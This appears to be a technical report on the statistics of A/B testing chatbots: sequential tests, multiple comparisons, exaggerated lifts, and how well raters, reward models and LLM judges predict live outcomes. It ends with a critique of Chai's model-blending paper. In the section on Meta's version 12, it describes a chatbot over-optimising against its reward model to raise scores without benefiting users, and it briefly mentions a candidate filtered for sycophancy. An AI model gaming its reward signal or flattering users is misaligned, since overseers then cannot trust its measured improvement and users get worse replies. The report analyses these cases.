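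Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) note in *Always Valid Inference* that if a team checks after every observation and keeps testing until it finds a significant difference, it will eventually find one when the two versions are identical. Even within 10,000 observations, the false-alarm rate more than doubles. They think users of A/B testing software have good reasons to look early, so the statistics should accommodate them.

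Clinical trials faced this problem first. *Group sequential* methods fix the number of checks in advance and make the threshold stricter. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) names the two classic families. Pocock's uses the same threshold at every check, while O'Brien and Fleming's is very strict early and close to 5% at the end. For five checks with an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the thresholds for P are:

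| Check | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

The running example, with a P value of 0.034, would be significant at the fifth check under O'Brien–Fleming but not under Pocock. O'Brien–Fleming therefore suits a team that expects to run most tests to the end and wants to stop early only for a very strong result.

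Teams that cannot set the schedule of checks in advance can use an alpha-spending function. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement* (2024) describes how the function spreads the 5% false-positive rate over the course of the test. If the team spreads it evenly, a first check after one fifth of the data uses one percentage point, so its p-value threshold is 0.01. The team has to calculate later thresholds numerically because the checks share data.

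Johari and colleagues go further and allow a check at any moment. Their method, the mixture sequential probability ratio test, compares how well two assumptions explain the data: that the versions are equal, and that the true difference comes from a bell curve of plausible differences centred on zero. With d as the observed difference, V as its squared standard error and τ as the standard deviation of the plausible differences, the ratio is approximately

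Λ = √(V / (V + τ²)) × exp(τ² d² / (2V (V + τ²)))

The team may stop and declare a difference when Λ reaches 20. If the versions are equal, Λ has an expected value of 1 at every moment, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%, however often the team looks. The "always valid" P value is 1 divided by the highest Λ so far.

In the example, d is 0.9 and V is 0.18. If plausible differences have a standard deviation τ of 0.8 messages (a 4% lift), Λ is 2.7 and the always valid P value is 0.37, compared with 0.034 for a single planned look. To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference would have to be 3.1 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. If it stayed at 0.9 messages, Λ would pass 20, the threshold for that level, at about 20,500 users per arm, twice the present number. The always valid test lets the team check results at any time and stop early when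 an effect is large, but it takes longer to detect small effects. The choice of τ need not be precise, since a value ten times too large or too small lengthened the average test by less than 5% in Johari and colleagues' simulations.

The testing company Optimizely, where two of the three worked, launched a version of the method in January 2015. Adobe's platform uses a related tool, the confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals with a 95% probability that every interval contains the true value. To find the lower limit for a lift, *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) divides the low end of the test arm's interval by the high end of the control arm's. For the upper limit, it divides the high end of the test arm's interval by the low end of the control arm's. This is safe but cautious, because it allows both averages to be off by their full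 margins in opposite directions.

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports simulations with survey data in which nothing the respondents saw affected their choices. The simulations tested for an effect after every tenth respondent from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary P values produced far too many false alarms, while anytime-valid P values kept the false-alarm rate below 5%.

Sequential methods protect only against chance differences, so weekends and novelty effects are still reasons to run a chatbot test for at least one or two full weeks, even when the sequential test permits stopping earlier.

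### Many metrics, arms and subgroups

Comparing two versions on many metrics raises the chance of a false positive, just as checking one metric repeatedly does. If the versions are identical and are compared on 20 independent metrics at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Chatbot metrics are usually correlated, which reduces this chance but doesn't eliminate the problem.

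A single primary metric, chosen in advance, needs no correction for multiple comparisons. With guardrails, the risk is blocking a harmless version by chance. If a team has ten independent guardrails and blocks the launch whenever any one is significantly worse, it will stop about 22% of harmless versions. Setting a numeric limit on how much each guardrail may worsen, instead of relying on significance alone, reduces these false alarms if the test is large enough.

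When several results could each lead to a launch, the simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Suppose a team tests five new versions against one control arm and gets P values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. The threshold becomes 0.05 / 5 = 0.01, and only the first version passes. This limits the chance of any false alarm among the five to at most 5%.

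Many teams would accept an occasional false alarm in exchange for missing fewer improvements. They can control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the P values and compares the smallest with 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. The largest P value within its limit counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones. Here the third P value, 0.028, is within its limit of 0.03, while the fourth, 0.045, exceeds its limit of 0.04, so three versions pass.

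Without any correction, the share of false results depends on how many of the tested changes have no effect. *Ranking by Lifts* (2024) cites an earlier finding that up to 25% of uncorrected results were false. In its own simulations, where 80% of the changes had no effect, the share reached 50%.

A lift can be significant in one subgroup and not in another even when the new version works equally well for both. Suppose the lift is 6% among new users and 2% among returning users, each with a standard error of 2.5%. Only the first lift is significant, so a team might conclude that the new version works only for new users. But the lifts differ by 4 points with a standard error of 3.5, and if the true lifts were equal, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The team has to test the difference between the subgroups directly. It also has to define them by facts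 settled before the test, such as country or the date of joining. "Users who had long conversations" is not a valid subgroup, for the same reason that "users who accepted a fun fact" is not.

### How many wins are false

A team that looks once, at one metric, will still declare some false wins. How many depends on how often its ideas are good. Suppose it tests 1,000 candidate versions, of which 100 are truly better and 900 make no difference. At 80% power, 80 of the better ones win. The 5% threshold splits into 2.5% for gains and 2.5% for losses, so about 22 or 23 of the other 900 win by luck. Of roughly 102 wins, 22% are false. In general,

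false share = 0.025 × (1 − g) / [0.025 × (1 − g) + power × g]

where g is the share of candidates that are truly better. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, call this the false positive risk and calculate it from success rates that companies have published. At the 10% reported for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix it is 22%. At Microsoft's 33% it is 5.9%, and at the 8% of Airbnb's search team it is 26.4%.

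Low power makes a much larger share of wins false, because it reduces the number of true wins but not the number of false ones. With 20% power and one good idea in ten, 1,000 tests would produce on average 20 true wins and 22.5 false ones, so 53% of wins would be false. Kohavi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a published test of two web pages. In that test, 3 of 82 visitors to the old page became customers, compared with 12 of 75 visitors to the new one, a lift of 337% with a P value of 0.009. They estimate that the test had about 3% power to detect a more realistic lift of 10%. Even if one idea in three worked, a significant result from such a test would be false 63% of the time.

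A company can estimate g, the share of its candidates that are truly better, from its past tests. If those tests have 80% power and 10.25% of them end in a significant gain, then g is about 10%, because 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.025 × 0.9 = 0.1025. If offline evaluation filters out enough weak candidates to raise g from one in ten to one in three, the share of significant gains that are false falls from 22% to about 6%.

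A stricter threshold also lowers the share of wins that are false, but the tests then miss more of the better versions. With a threshold of 1% instead of 5% and the same number of users, the false share in the first example falls from 22% to 7%, but the tests find only 59 of the 100 better versions instead of 80. Repeating the test is often the better option. In a comment on the paper, Kohavi says that Airbnb's search team set its threshold at 1% and reran any test whose P value was between 0.01 and 0.10. If the team in the first example reran all its wins with new users, it would be left with 64 true wins and about 0.5 false ones on average.

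### Why significant lifts are too large

A real win can still be smaller than it looks. Suppose the true lift is 5% and the test has 2,500 users per arm. The standard error is about 4.2%, so a positive estimate must exceed 8.3% to be significant. Any significant positive result therefore overstates the lift by at least two thirds. The table shows the same calculation for other test sizes with the same true lift.

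| Users per arm | Smallest significant lift | Power | Average lift among significant gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | 16.6% | 9% | 20.5% |
| 2,500 | 8.3% | 22% | 10.7% |
| 10,000 | 4.2% | 65% | 6.2% |
| 40,000 | 2.1% | nearly 100% | 5.0% |

If the team averaged all its tests, significant or not, it would get an unbiased estimate of 5%. The bias arises because people remember, publish and act on the significant ones. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) shows that the exaggeration always falls as power rises, and puts it at about 2.9 times the true effect when power is 13%. At 6% power, according to figures in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026), significant results exaggerate the effect 9.7-fold on average, and 24% of them point in the wrong direction.

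An exaggerated lift can also make the next test too small. If the team with 2,500 users per arm believes its estimated lift of 10.7%, it will calculate that a confirmation test needs about 3,100 users per arm. Detecting the true lift of 5% takes about 14,000, so the confirmation test has only 26% power. If it fails, the team may blame a change in the users or the season.

Picking the best-scoring of several versions exaggerates its result, even without a significance threshold. Suppose three new versions are equally good, and each arm's average has a standard error of 0.3 messages. The version that scores best will on average look 0.25 messages better than it is, a spurious lift of 1.3%. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the questions a team may have at this point. Suppose two versions have true lifts of 5% and 3% but measured lifts of 6% and 8%. The team picks the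 second, whose measured lift is 5 points above its own true lift and 3 points above the better version's true lift. The team also loses 2 points of true lift by picking the weaker version.

Simulations suggest that the plain averages work best for deciding which version to launch, because a correction adds noise to the choice. They also suggest that a correction improves predictions of how much the launched version will gain when the versions perform similarly, but makes them worse when one version is far ahead.

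Repeated selection compounds the exaggeration. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, report eight rounds of A/B tests on Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health support chatbot. In each round, an automated system proposed changes to Ash's standing instructions, and the team tested one to three of them against the current version for about 48 hours. The team first excluded versions that did worse on safety or sycophancy, including one that gave sycophantic replies 13.8% of the time, against 2.7% in the control arm. It then adopted the remaining version with the largest gain in day-1 retention, whether or not the gain was statistically significant. Seven rounds produced a new version, and the seven gains multiplied together came to 29.4%, though only two of them passed the team's 95% threshold.

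Zhu and colleagues then corrected each gain by shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate towards the average of similar ones:

corrected gain = m + b × (measured gain − m), with b = t² / (t² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the measured gain, m is the average true gain across candidates, and t is the standard deviation of the true gains. From all 19 candidates, they estimated m at 1.02% and t at 1.88%. The eighth round's gain of 6.5%, with a standard error of 3.1%, shrinks to 2.5%. The corrected total is 13.2%, less than half the original total, with an interval from 4.4% to 22.7%.

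The corrected total still depends heavily on m. Seven gains of 1.02% multiply to 7.4%, more than half of that total, and with only 19 noisy candidates the standard error of m is roughly 0.8 points. If the average candidate did nothing, the total would be about 7.6%. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their interval leaves out the uncertainty in m and t. The app's overall day-1 retention rose by 13.7% over the same period, but other changes to the app may have contributed. They could have measured the total gain directly by keeping a group of users on the original instructions, but their policy forbids leaving people on a version they believe is worse.

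The most dependable correction is to test the chosen version again on new users, because chance variation in their results is independent of the chance that helped get it chosen. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), an account of tests on GitHub's programming assistant, reports that every experiment drew a fresh random sample of users. The new estimate is unbiased if the team reports it whatever it is and does not average it with the result that got the version chosen.

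## How well ratings and reward models predict the live result

Companies can run only a few live tests, so they accept or reject most new versions based on scores from paid raters, reward models or other language models. This makes sense only if those scores tend to predict what users would have done.

### What paid raters can tell apart

Paid raters are quick and fairly cheap, and using them doesn't expose any user to a faulty version. They can also explain problems that behaviour does not reveal. A log doesn't record why a user closed the app, but a rater can say that the bot contradicted itself or forgot which character it was playing. At Meta, some annotators gently provoked the characters and marked replies that didn't fit the character's description. Nie and colleagues report that a language model checking similar conversations found such replies in 26.6% of cases for version 2 and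 5.8% for version 8. Engagement metrics might not have shown this, because people can keep talking to a character that drops its role.

In 2022, Smith and colleagues measured how well five ways of using raters could tell chatbots apart. The methods were scores for each reply, a final score, side-by-side choices, and two forms of Acute-Eval, one using workers' chats with each bot and the other using each bot's chats with a copy of itself. They compared the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot with a version allowed to write very short replies, the 90-million-parameter version, and a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit posts but not further trained on dialogue.

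The table gives the standard model's win rate when workers were asked which bot they would prefer for a long conversation. For single-bot ratings, the researchers calculated how often the standard model's ratings would beat the other model's.

| Method | Against short replies | Against the small model | Against no dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side choice at each turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
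| Acute-Eval, chats with workers | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Acute-Eval, bots chatting with themselves | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Mark for each reply | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Final score | 58% | 60% | 71% |

People noticed the difference in length when they saw two bots together, but hardly noticed it when they saw only one. The model without dialogue training often wrote replies that made little sense in context. This was obvious to people talking with it but less so to people reading the transcript. The large and small models scored similarly under every method.

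Comparing two models on the study's three questions (preference, humanness and interest) took about 9 hours of work with single-bot ratings and 17 or 18 with side-by-side choices or Acute-Eval. Rating a bot took 4.4 hours and covered all three questions at once, while each question about a pair of models took 5.7 hours with side-by-side choices and 6.0 with Acute-Eval. The single-bot ratings were less stable. Across blocks of 45 minutes of work, the win rate from final scores had a standard deviation of 14 to 16 points, compared with 6 to 9 for Acute-Eval on self-chats.

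A method scored well in this study if it gave a large margin to the model the researchers expected to win. This measures the method's sensitivity, which does not guarantee that it predicts what users will do. The workers who chose the longer replies often explained their choice with words such as "information" and "detailed", but someone chatting on a phone for fun may not share that preference.

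### Meta's versions before launch

Meta has published both kinds of evidence for the same chatbots. Versions 2, 3 and 4 went through small live tests before launch, with these results against the previous version:

| Version | Raters' win rate | Reward model's win rate | Lift in breadth | Lift in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.3% | 53.6% | +0.84% ± 0.74 | +3.2% ± 2.7 |
| 3 | 50.4% | 56.5% | +0.40% ± 0.74 | +2.6% ± 2.5 |
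| 4 | 50.2% | 57.4% | +0.62% ± 1.1 | +2.1% ± 3.9 |

All six lifts are in the same direction as the raters' votes, but three versions are too few, the margins too small and the intervals too wide to tell whether a stronger preference among raters goes with a larger lift. Meta used raters for these comparisons only until launch, so nobody can compare the raters' votes with results from the larger live tests that followed.

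The reward model scored every version more favorably than the raters did, by 2 points for version 2 and 7 points for version 4. This is probably because Meta trained each chatbot to score well with its reward models, which biased the reward model towards the newer version.

### The failure of version 12

The reward model compared each of the eight versions that Meta tested live after launch with its predecessor on two sets of prompts. The internal set came from staff and contractors who tried out the characters, and the other came from real user traffic. The margins for the lifts are rounded because the intervals are slightly lopsided.

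| Version | Win rate, internal prompts | Win rate, user prompts | Lift in breadth | Lift in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.7% | 52.2% | −0.38% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 |
| 9 | 59.4% | 53.6% | +1.73% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 |
| 10 | 65.8% | 63.7% | +2.09% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 |
| 11 | 63.7% | 66.5% | +4.47% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 |
| 12 | 43.7% | 70.7% | +0.05% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 |
| 13 | 57.3% | 58.8% | +2.12% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 |
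| 14 | 57.3% | 68.1% | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 |
| 15 | 50.3% | 55.7% | +0.41% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 |

Without version 12, the win rate on user prompts is a good guide to engagement breadth. It puts the other seven versions in the same order as engagement breadth does, apart from two swaps between neighbours. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.93. With version 12 included, it falls to 0.45, because that version had the highest win rate but one of the smallest lifts.

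Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to over-optimisation. Training makes the chatbot more likely to write replies that the reward model scores highly. But the reward model learns from a limited set of human choices, and its scores are reliable only for replies similar to those in that set. Early in the chatbot's training, a higher score usually means a better reply. Once the easy improvements run out, the chatbot can still raise its score by drifting towards whatever the reward model overvalues, so the win rate keeps rising without any benefit to users.

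Meta's tests of the reward models make this plausible, since the models' accuracy fell quickly on newer chats. A model trained on data up to 18 October 2024 agreed with annotators on 64% of the newest comparisons from interactive chats in its training period. On the 18 November batch, it agreed with them 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Meta released version 12 on 25 November but does not say which reward model it used in training.

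Meta then set a 65% ceiling for win rates because of this one failure, but a single failure can't show where the limit should be. Three versions exceeded 65%, and the two that didn't fail, versions 11 and 14, had the largest lifts in breadth of all eight. One failure in three cases is compatible with a true failure rate of anywhere from 1% to 91%. Of the five versions below the ceiling, one, version 8, showed no clear gain on either measure. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the new limit, but their own results put version 14 at 68.1%, or 64.0% with a second reward model that reads both replies together. Elsewhere they mention a limit of 70%.

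The ceiling is harmless as a reason to look more closely, but as a strict rule it would have rejected Meta's best version for breadth. The internal prompts may give a better warning. Only versions 8 and 12 won less than half of their comparisons on these prompts, and they are also the only two versions with a negative lift on either measure. The chance of picking the right two out of eight at random is 1 in 28. However, version 8 was practically tied at 49.7%, and a pattern found after seeing the results needs a fresh test.

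### Seven wins out of eight

In Meta's table of these tests, six of the eight versions had a positive lift in both breadth and depth. Meta's summary gives the number as seven. Seven versions were positive on breadth and seven on depth, but they were not the same seven.

If none of the versions had made any difference, each lift would have had an even chance of being positive, and at least seven of the eight would have been positive 3.5% of the time (9 in 256). The count alone is therefore only moderate evidence, and it gives version 12's gain of 0.05% the same weight as version 14's gain of 8.8%. The individual tests are much stronger evidence. Some of the updates clearly worked, since five of the eight lifts in breadth are significantly above zero, which chance alone would produce about once in two million such series.

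Their total effect is harder to work out. Multiplying the eight lifts gives a gain of 21% in breadth and 74% in depth, but this assumes that each lift lasted beyond its seven-day test and carries over from one baseline to the next. Version 13 gained 19.4% in depth against a baseline that had just lost 2.9%, so part of its gain may be a recovery. Statistically significant lifts also tend to be exaggerated. Some of the improvement came from pictures rather than better conversation. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, and testing them against text-only chat gave a 1.7% lift in breadth, about the same as version 9's whole lift. Meta's chart shows engagement rising over the period, but Meta says that model updates do not account for all of the growth.

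### Public arenas

Chatbot Arena is a cheaper source of human judgement than paid raters. It converts visitors' votes into a score for each model, and a 100-point lead over another model corresponds to winning about 64% of the decided votes between them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these comparisons. Its main criticism was that some developers could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 such versions before releasing Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (models anyone can download) together received 30%. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of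 the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.

Arena, as the site's operator is now called, replied that any developer could test private versions and that its policy on this had been public since March 2024. It estimated that picking the best version gains about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that this gain vanishes as new votes arrive. A lead of 11 points corresponds to a win rate of 51.6%. Arena said that the figure of more than 100 points, which it attributed to its critics, came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread. It also objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the experiment is weak evidence about human votes.

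The size of the gain depends mostly on how noisy each score is. If 27 models are equally good, the highest score is on average about two standard errors above their true value. The reply gives a margin of ±27 points for one of Cohere's test models. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 14 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 such models would gain about 28 points. That is far below 100, but most teams would not want to ignore it.

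By April 2026, Arena was marking scores from private testing as preliminary until it had collected enough votes after the model's release, and it kept a public list of retired models. It had not met the critics' demand that it publish every private score.

A few votes can also decide a small lead on the leaderboard. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing two votes, 0.003% of the data, changed the top model. The method searches for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, and the old and new top models were both previews of GPT-4, so the result mainly shows that the order of nearly tied models isn't meaningful. Voters' standards also rise over time, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* studies using fixed models that the site's visitors judge over many months.

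*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive a model's answers are to typical users with typical questions, and miss how well it performs in long, consequential tasks. The argument rests on the earlier findings, not new data. Appeal to typical users is part of what a company with a companion app wants, but the leaderboard's voters are not the company's users, and fairer leaderboard rules would not change that.

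### Language models as judges

The most favourable evidence that a language model's grades predict live results comes from Nubank, a Latin American bank. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes ten successive versions of the bank's chatbot for questions about card deliveries. It compares how often each version failed a language model's checks with a satisfaction score from customers after the chat. The best versions cut the failure rate by 20 to 25 percentage points and raised the satisfaction score by as much as 37 points. Version 6 barely improved on either measure.

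The relationship is less general than it looks. The team used the checks to discard unpromising versions, so the comparison omits most cases in which customers might have liked a version that the judge rated poorly. The later versions could also do more, such as reissue a lost card, which would improve both the failure rate and satisfaction. The gain in satisfaction for a given drop in failures also differed widely between products. For a chatbot that handles overdue loans, a 3.5-point drop in failures accompanied a 40-point gain in satisfaction. For one that explains credit limits, drops of 11 and 15 points on two of the checks accompanied a gain of 4.5 points. These bots' tasks also have something close to a right answer, which open-domain chat lacks.

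*SkillChain* (2026) reports a new version of a shopping assistant that beat the old one in a language model's ratings, in human ratings and in a one-week A/B test with about 80,000 daily users in the test arm. But on practical requests, the language model rated the two versions almost the same, while the human raters strongly preferred the new one. Outside chat, *A/B Agent* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's scores for proposed product strategies and their online results. Given one strategy that helped and one that hurt, the model scored the helpful one higher 87% of the time.

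### The trap of always predicting a win

High accuracy can be worthless if most of the tests have the same outcome. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, tried to predict the winners of 330 real A/B tests from screenshots of the two web pages. The tests came from a consultancy's case library, and people tend to collect their successes. The new page had won 76% of the tests, so always picking it would have been 76% accurate.

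Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond what chance would give, divided by the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In one set of 33 tests on which the model was unanimous, the new page won 31. The model wrongly picked the old page in six of those and missed both tests that the old page won. It was right in 25 tests, or 76%, but random guesses in the same proportions would be right 78% of the time, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was −0.10. Kappa was 0.14 on all 330 tests, slightly better than chance, and 0.11 on the tests with statistically significant results, with an interval that included zero. Different models and prompts agreed with one another far more than with the outcomes, so asking several models adds little. These mostly negative results are more credible because Dooskin works for Squoosh,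 a company that sells AI reviews of web pages.

Meta's figures have the same problem. On user prompts, the reward model scored the new version higher all eight times. It got the direction of the change in breadth right seven times out of eight, but always predicting a win would have done equally well. The direction it predicted therefore carried no information, though its win rates did carry some about the size of the lifts.

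### Simulated users

Some researchers replace the users with a language model. They give it a description of a customer, show it one version or both, and ask what the customer would do. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, tried this at Amazon on 67 past tests of marketing banners. For each test they created 1,000 simulated customers, each based on a real customer who had taken part. The simulation got the direction right 70% of the time. Always predicting a gain would have scored 57%, and a rerun of the same real test would have matched the original only 69% of the time, because the effects were so small. This left little room to measure predictive skill, and Hut and Masoero conclude that the simulation's score is not clear evidence of it.

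The simulated customers also reacted far too strongly. Adjusting the model to the customers' real behaviour before each test cut the squared error about 77-fold in 16 of the tests. Persson (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, found the opposite error with headlines from the news site Upworthy. The raw model responses recovered only 39% of the effect on human readers. Because the error can go in either direction, a team can't apply a standard discount and needs data from real people to find the right correction.

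In a real A/B test, a user's age and temperament are the same whichever version they get. A simulated user has only the traits in its description, and the model makes up the rest during the conversation. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) shows that two simulated users with identical descriptions can develop different traits when they talk to different versions. The two groups then differ in their users as well as their chatbots, so the comparison loses the benefit of random assignment. Writing the relevant traits into the description reduces the problem. In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Łajewska and Mansour (2026) build their descriptions from records of real behaviour, because invented ones may lack the variety of a real population.

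### When an offline result can replace a live test

A judge can agree with human raters on every reply and still be useless for deciding which changes to launch. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) argues that a company has to know whether past changes with larger offline gains also had larger live gains. The company can learn this only from a record of comparable changes for which it measured both.

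Noise in both measurements makes offline gains look less predictive of live gains than they are. In one example, true offline gains explain 60% of the variation in true live gains, but a plain analysis of the noisy measurements would find only 24%. A company that finds a weak correlation in its records may therefore have a true correlation strong enough to be useful. It can correct for the noise if it knows the standard errors.

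A judge that treats the two versions differently is worse than one that treats them alike, because more data do not correct its error. Suppose 63% of the old version's replies and 65% of the new version's are good. The judge recognises 90% of the old version's good replies but only 87% of the new version's, and it wrongly passes 5% of the bad replies from either. It will pass 58.55% of the old replies and 58.30% of the new ones, so a real gain of 2 points looks like a small loss. The error can also favour the new version. This can easily happen when a chatbot is trained against its own judge, which fits Meta's account of version 12.

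Even a good offline measure can replace a live test for only some decisions. In Schultzberg's main example, a company accepts a 10% risk of launching a change that does not help. It could launch without a live test if the offline gain were at least 2.9 points and drop the change if the loss were at least 3.0 points. The 80% of cases between these limits would still need an A/B test. When he applied the method to 183 Upworthy headline tests, a language model's ratings of how informative the headlines were explained about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. Launching without a live test would have required an offline gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline needed a live test.

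A company that starts launching changes based on offline results alone no longer sees live results for the changes it launches or drops, so it stops collecting the evidence that justified relying on offline results. Schultzberg recommends still A/B testing a random sample of those changes.

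## A published win checked step by step: three small models against GPT-3.5

In January 2024, Chai Research reported a live test in which three small language models, taking turns at random, beat a much larger one from OpenAI. The paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu et al.), is subtitled "Cheaper, Better Alternative to Trillion-Parameters LLM". The news article *Beyond Behemoths* (Synced, 2024) repeated that models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, had outperformed the 175-billion-parameter ChatGPT. The test ran for thirty days on real users in random groups, which is better evidence than most such claims have, but it supports a much weaker claim than the subtitle makes.

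### How blending works

Each time the user sends a message, the software picks one of the three models with equal probability to write the reply. The chosen model's input is the whole conversation so far, including the other two models' replies.

Lu and colleagues derive the method from ensembling, the practice of averaging the predictions of several models. With three models, the averaged probability of a reply r after a conversation h is

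P(r | h) = [P₁(r | h) + P₂(r | h) + P₃(r | h)] / 3

Picking a model at random and sampling one reply from it is the same as sampling from this average. If one model produces a certain joke 30% of the time and the other two never do, the blend produces it 10% of the time. Only one model runs for each reply, so the blend uses about as much compute as its components do on average.

For a single reply, the blend's quality is also an average, so it can't exceed that of the best component. If users would rate isolated replies from the three models 3.2, 3.4 and 3.6, they would rate the blend 3.4 on average. A blend that beats all its components must therefore gain from switching models mid-conversation. This is the same carry-over that distorts a test with assignment by message, except that here it is part of the product. A plausible reason for the gain is that language models tend to copy the style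 of their own earlier replies, and text from another model interrupts that pattern.

Lu and colleagues attribute the win to the component models' different strengths, but they had no arm that could test this explanation. They could have tested whether randomness matters by rotating the models in a fixed order, and whether switching matters by picking one model for each whole conversation.

### The five arms

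Chai gave each of five groups of new users a different chatbot. Three groups each got one small model, either Pygmalion (the control), Chai's own model or Vicuna. The fourth group got the blend, and the fifth got Davinci, a GPT-3.5 model that Chai used through OpenAI's paid interface.

| Arm | Parameters (billions) | Computing per reply | Engagement at the start (Δα) | Change over time (Δγ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
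| Pygmalion | 6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chai model | 6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Vicuna | 13 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Blend | 6, 6 and 13 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 | 29.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The last two columns come from curves fitted to each arm's engagement relative to Pygmalion, and higher is better in both.

The comparison between the blend and its own components is the fairest part of the test, because all of them had the same kind of tuning and ran in the same app. Its result is also the strangest. The three components hardly differ in engagement, yet mixing them produced a gain several times larger than any gap between them, and larger than GPT-3.5's gain. The effect may be real, but the team should also check for a bug or an unnoticed difference between the arms. The retry button is one place to look. If regenerating a reply in the blended arm brought in a different model, the alternatives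 would have varied more, and some users may have pressed the button for fun. Lu and colleagues don't describe how retries worked there.

### Group size, day and margin of error

Lu and colleagues write that each arm had at least 10,000 users, but the caption of their main chart gives 5,000. If 10% of users are still active on the day being compared, a 10% lead over GPT-3.5 would be significant with 10,000 users per arm (a margin of about ±8%) but not with 5,000 (±12%).

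They publish no margins, and they don't give the number of users who came back in each arm, which would let a reader calculate the margins.

The day is also unclear, because the text discusses results for day 20 but the caption labels the charts day 30. Apps usually report retention for day 1, 7 or 30, so day 20 is unusual. If the researchers picked it after seeing the curves, they may have picked a day that suited the blend. The discrepancy could equally be left over from an earlier draft.

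The blend's wins on retention and engagement are also less independent than they look. Lu and colleagues divide engagement by everyone assigned to the arm, so on any day

engagement per assigned user = share of users active × time per active user

An arm that keeps more users will therefore score higher on engagement even if each user chats for the same amount of time. If retention is 20% higher and engagement 60% higher than in the control arm, time per active user is 33% higher (1.6 / 1.2 ≈ 1.33). The rest of the engagement gain comes from higher retention, which has already been counted.

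### Which model lost

Lu and colleagues name ChatGPT as the defeated model in their abstract, but their experiment used Davinci. They treat the names as interchangeable, although ChatGPT was a product with chat-tuned models and its own instructions and interface, while Davinci was a general text model for developers. The experiment included no model with a trillion parameters, and the figure of 175 billion is uncertain, because OpenAI published it for GPT-3 in 2020 and never gave a size for GPT-3.5.

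Chai had also trained all three small models further on conversations and used a reward model to choose among several drafts of each reply. Lu and colleagues mention neither step for GPT-3.5. In Chai's 2023 study, adding such a reward model to an otherwise unchanged chatbot raised day-30 retention by 12% to 30%, so the reward model alone might account for a win over GPT-3.5. The test compared finished products, which was enough for Chai to choose one, but it can't show that the small models won despite their size, because size was only one of several differences. Chai could have come closer to isolating the effect of size by passing several GPT-3.5 drafts through the same reward model.

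Response speed may also have differed. Chai's app shows a reply only when it is complete, and GPT-3.5's replies had to come from another company's servers. Lu and colleagues don't report response times. Chai had already found that one extra second shortens conversations by about 3%, so a delay of two or three seconds on either side would have changed the result noticeably, in an unknown direction.

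The claim that the blend needs less computing holds up better, though the computing column overstates the difference. The column is the parameter count divided by six billion, which gives GPT-3.5 a figure 21 times the blend's. But the reward model needs several drafts to choose from. With four drafts, the blend's figure rises from 1.4 to about 5.6, and the gap shrinks to a factor of five. In Latent Space's podcast interview *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, Chai's founder William Beauchamp says that the company now generates 16 drafts for each reply, which would bring the figure to 22, not far below GPT-3.5's 29. The blend's true figures are lower, because the drafts share the work of processing the conversation.

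### The fitted curves

Retention falls quickly in the first days and slowly afterwards. Lu and colleagues describe it with a power law,

R(k) = R(1) × k^β

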